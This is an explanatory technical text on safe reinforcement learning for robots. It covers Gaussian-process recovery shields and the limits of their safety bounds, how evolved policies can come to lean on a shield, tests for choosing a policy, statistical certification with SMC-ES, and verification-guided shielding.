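A shield's guarantee applies to the system its model describes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) is unusually explicit about the conditions. Its shield starts without a full model and learns one from data using Gaussian processes, which attach a measure of uncertainty to every prediction. For each action the policy proposes, the shield predicts the result of taking that action and then handing control to a backup controller for a fixed number of steps. The predictions form a series of regions that should contain the true state with high probability. The shield accepts the action if all the regions lie within the safety limits and the last lies inside a set of states where the backup is known to be safe indefinitely. Otherwise, the backup takes over immediately.

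Each decision carries a small permitted risk εₜ, and the risks add up over an episode:

P(no violation) ≥ 1 − Σₜ εₜ.

For a simulated one-legged hopping robot, the permitted risk was 1 in 10,000 per step over 1,000 steps, so the guaranteed lower bound on the probability of a safe episode was only 0.90. The bounds in the other tasks ranged from 0.90 to 0.99. At the end of training, the measured probability of safety was 1.000 in all ten tasks.

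The bound requires someone to supply the backup controller and its safe set in advance. It also assumes that the machine responds smoothly to small changes, that disturbances stay within known limits, and that the learned model's errors are no larger than its stated uncertainty allows. The calculation treats the predicted states as normally distributed, but in the obstacle-avoidance tasks, the predictions from 12 to 20 steps ahead all failed a statistical test of normality. Goodall notes that the approximate sampling used in the test may partly explain the failures.

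If an assumption is false, the bound can't be used to estimate the real risk. The shield let violations through early in training, before the model was well calibrated. It prevented them once the model had improved, but the learned policy was still unsafe without the shield when training ended. A change in the machine can make a calibrated model wrong again.

How much harm this does depends on the policy. Suppose the two controllers that drove towards a wall 10 m away run on a robot whose worn brakes can slow it at no more than 1.5 m/s², while its shield still assumes 2 m/s². With the controller that always proposes full acceleration, the shield takes over 5 m from the wall, at a speed of 4.5 m/s. The robot now needs 6.7 m to stop, so it hits the wall at 2.2 m/s in every episode. The controller that brakes by itself at 1 m/s² still stops short of the wall, because the worn brakes can provide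 that deceleration.

The shield and its error are the same in both cases. When fitness rewards speed, selection favours the full-acceleration controller. This controller crashes because it always takes the robot to the edge of what the model classifies as safe, where a small error in the model matters most.

### If the shield misses one unsafe proposal in a thousand

Even a shield with a good model may occasionally miss an unsafe proposal, for example because of a sensor fault. Suppose a shield misses one unsafe proposal in 1,000, and two policies have equal shielded fitness, but one proposes an unsafe action in 1 per cent of steps and the other in 40 per cent. The expected number of harmful actions is n × u × m, where n is the number of steps, u is the share of steps with an unsafe proposal and m is the share of unsafe proposals that the shield misses.

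| In 10,000 steps | 1% policy | 40% policy |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe proposals | 100 | 4,000 |
| Expected harmful actions | 0.1 | 4 |
| Chance of at least one harmful action | 9.5% | 98.2% |

The expected numbers assume that the shield misses the same share of both policies' unsafe proposals, and that a miss doesn't change how often the policy proposes unsafe actions later. In practice, a crash would end the episode. The last row also assumes that misses are independent. If they come in bursts, the chance of at least one is lower for the same expected number.

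The most doubtful of these assumptions is that the shield's miss rate is the same for both policies. Suppose the shield's sensor often fails to detect glass doors, and the 1 per cent policy makes all its unsafe proposals in front of them. If the shield misses one in ten of these proposals, this policy takes 10 harmful actions in 10,000 steps, more than the other policy's 4. Evolution can also raise the miss rate. If some unsafe actions earn extra reward without ending the episode, selection will favour policies that propose them where the shield fails to react. A miss rate measured on random proposals would then underestimate the evolved champion's miss rate.

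### What to measure before choosing a champion

Counting accidents with the shield on is a slow way to tell these two policies apart. In 50 test episodes of 200 steps each, the 1 per cent policy would probably have no accidents and the other would have about four. Measuring the intervention rate is much faster, because in the first 100 steps the shield would override about one proposal from the 1 per cent policy and about 40 from the other.

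However, the intervention rate also depends on how cautious the shield is. On the hopping robot, Goodall's shield intervened at every step, and the robot earned exactly the 1,000 points available for staying upright. The learned policy never controlled the robot, so the score measured only the backup controller. The paper links such results to the quality of the backup controller and the size of the safe set that engineers can verify for it. Therefore, neither a 100 per cent intervention rate nor a perfect safety record shows whether the learned policy is good or bad.

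The size of a correction shows how far the proposal is from the shield's limit, but not how far it is from harm. In the ledge example, the shield shortens a 9.5 m drive by 0.5 m, although the full drive would have been safe. It shortens a 10.5 m drive by 1.5 m, and the full drive would have ended in a fall. Simulating the rejected proposals, as Phan and colleagues did, is more informative.

Running the policy in simulation with the shield off is the most direct test of whether it depends on the shield, but it doesn't show how well the policy will work with the shield on. In the touchdown game, the rival with the best results without the filter lost a third of its wins when the filter was added. The test can also miss errors that the simulator and the shield have in common. If both assume the brakes can deliver 2 m/s² of deceleration, the test won't show what happens when the brakes are worn.

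A further test is to alter the shield or the environment on purpose. The table shows what happens to four controllers in the ledge example, with fitness again equal to the distance covered or 0 for a fall:

| Test | θ = 8 | θ = 9 | θ = 11 | θ = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original shield, capping drives at 9 m | 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Cap moved to 9.5 m | 8 | 9 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Cap moved to 10.5 m | 8 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
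| Shield ignores one proposal in ten (average) | 8 | 9 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Ledge moved to 8.5 m, shield unchanged | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Loosening the shield slightly makes the unsafe controllers look better, and only a cap beyond the ledge shows that they are unsafe. The 9 m controller is safe without the shield in the original environment, but the last row shows that it has too little margin to survive a small change in the ledge's position. The shield-off test can't show this. The 8 m controller, which scored lowest behind the original shield, is the only one that passes every test.

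These tests cover only the changes the experimenter thought of, and the size of each change matters as much as its kind. They are most useful when run on several high-scoring candidates from separate searches, because if only the winner is tested and it fails, there may be nothing left to deploy.

### Certifying an evolved policy

Unlike an informal series of tests, a statistical certificate gives a stated limit on the probability of failure. *SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) combines an evolution strategy with statistical model checking, which runs a system in randomly drawn scenarios until the results support a precise claim. Each scenario consists of a starting state and all the disturbances during the run.

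The method alternates between search and verification:

1. The evolution strategy looks for a policy that breaks no safety rule in a small set of scenarios, and records its lowest reward in any of them.
2. The verifier draws new scenarios at random and checks that the policy stays safe and earns at least that reward, minus a small tolerance.
3. If the policy fails in some of these scenarios, they join the set and the search resumes. If it passes enough in a row, the method returns it with a certificate.

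The first search maximises average results over the selected scenarios, and later searches concentrate on the worst. Safety violations incur a fitness penalty. The algorithm adjusts the penalty's weight during the search, so the experimenter doesn't have to find one good value in advance.

Curcio and colleagues set both the permitted failure rate and the permitted error of the test to 1 per cent. If a policy is certified, there is therefore at least 99 per cent confidence that it fails in no more than 1 per cent of scenarios. A policy that fails more often has less than a 1 per cent chance of passing 459 random scenarios in a row. Testing many candidates makes it more likely that a bad one will pass by luck, but the researchers required well over 1,000 consecutive successes. A policy that fails more than 1 per cent of the time would pass 1,000 in a row less than once in 23,000 attempts.

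They first applied the safety part of the test to 25 publicly available policies for simulated walking robots, trained with seven standard algorithms. Only six passed. They then evolved their own policies for the same four robots. The table compares the minimum reward that each certificate covers with the best average reward among the published methods they list:

| Robot | Certified minimum, *SMC-ES* | Certified minimum with noise | Best published average |
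|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 12,240 | 10,978 | 11,888 |
| Ant | 6,505 | 5,766 | 10,133 |
| Walker | 6,482 | 4,722 | 7,397 |
| Hopper | 3,763 | 3,272 | 4,104 |

The noise was random error with a standard deviation of 1 per cent in the sensors and motors. In six further tasks, the reward encouraged speed but a safety rule limited it, and all six evolved policies passed verification. This result is useful for neuroevolution because policies with such conflicting incentives would be expected to rely on a shield, and these policies had none.

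The certificate supports a weaker claim than some of the paper's language suggests. Curcio and colleagues write that the humanoid never falls from any starting state, but the certified limit of a 1 per cent failure rate would allow 100 failures in 10,000 runs. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 at the same confidence would take about 46,000 consecutive successes. The certificate also applies only to scenarios drawn from the simulator, and the researchers leave tests on real robots to future work.

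The method needs a lot of computation. Evolving a policy for the humanoid took 16.6 hours on up to 1,000 processor cores, equivalent to about 10,900 hours on one core. The gradient-based methods it was compared with took between 5 and 20 hours on a single graphics processor. The method avoids risk to hardware only by evolving policies in simulation, so it offers no protection to someone who has to evolve them on a physical robot.

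The same verifier could test a policy selected behind a shield with the shield on, with it off, or both. A certificate for the policy and shield together does not cover the policy alone. With the shield off, the verifier would return a verdict and the scenarios the policy failed, and the experimenter could add those scenarios to the next search.

Verification-guided shielding uses a formal check of the policy to decide where the shield needs to run. Before deployment, a verification program divides the policy network's possible inputs into regions and tries to prove that the policy proposes only safe actions throughout each one. At run time, the shield operates only in regions where the proof failed. This can save considerable computing time when the shield has to simulate many steps ahead for every decision. If a robot spends 95 per cent of its time in verified regions, the shield has to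 check only one step in 20.

The saving would be smaller for a policy that depends heavily on its shield. The controller that always proposes full acceleration would fail verification in every state where it is too close to the wall for its speed, so the shield would have to remain active there. An experimenter could compare candidates by how much of their operating time falls in unverified regions, though this is an imperfect measure of danger because a verifier may fail to prove that a safe region is safe. The proof also depends on the safety rule and the model behind it. If the proof and the shield both assume the wrong braking limit, switching the shield off in a verified region adds to the risk.
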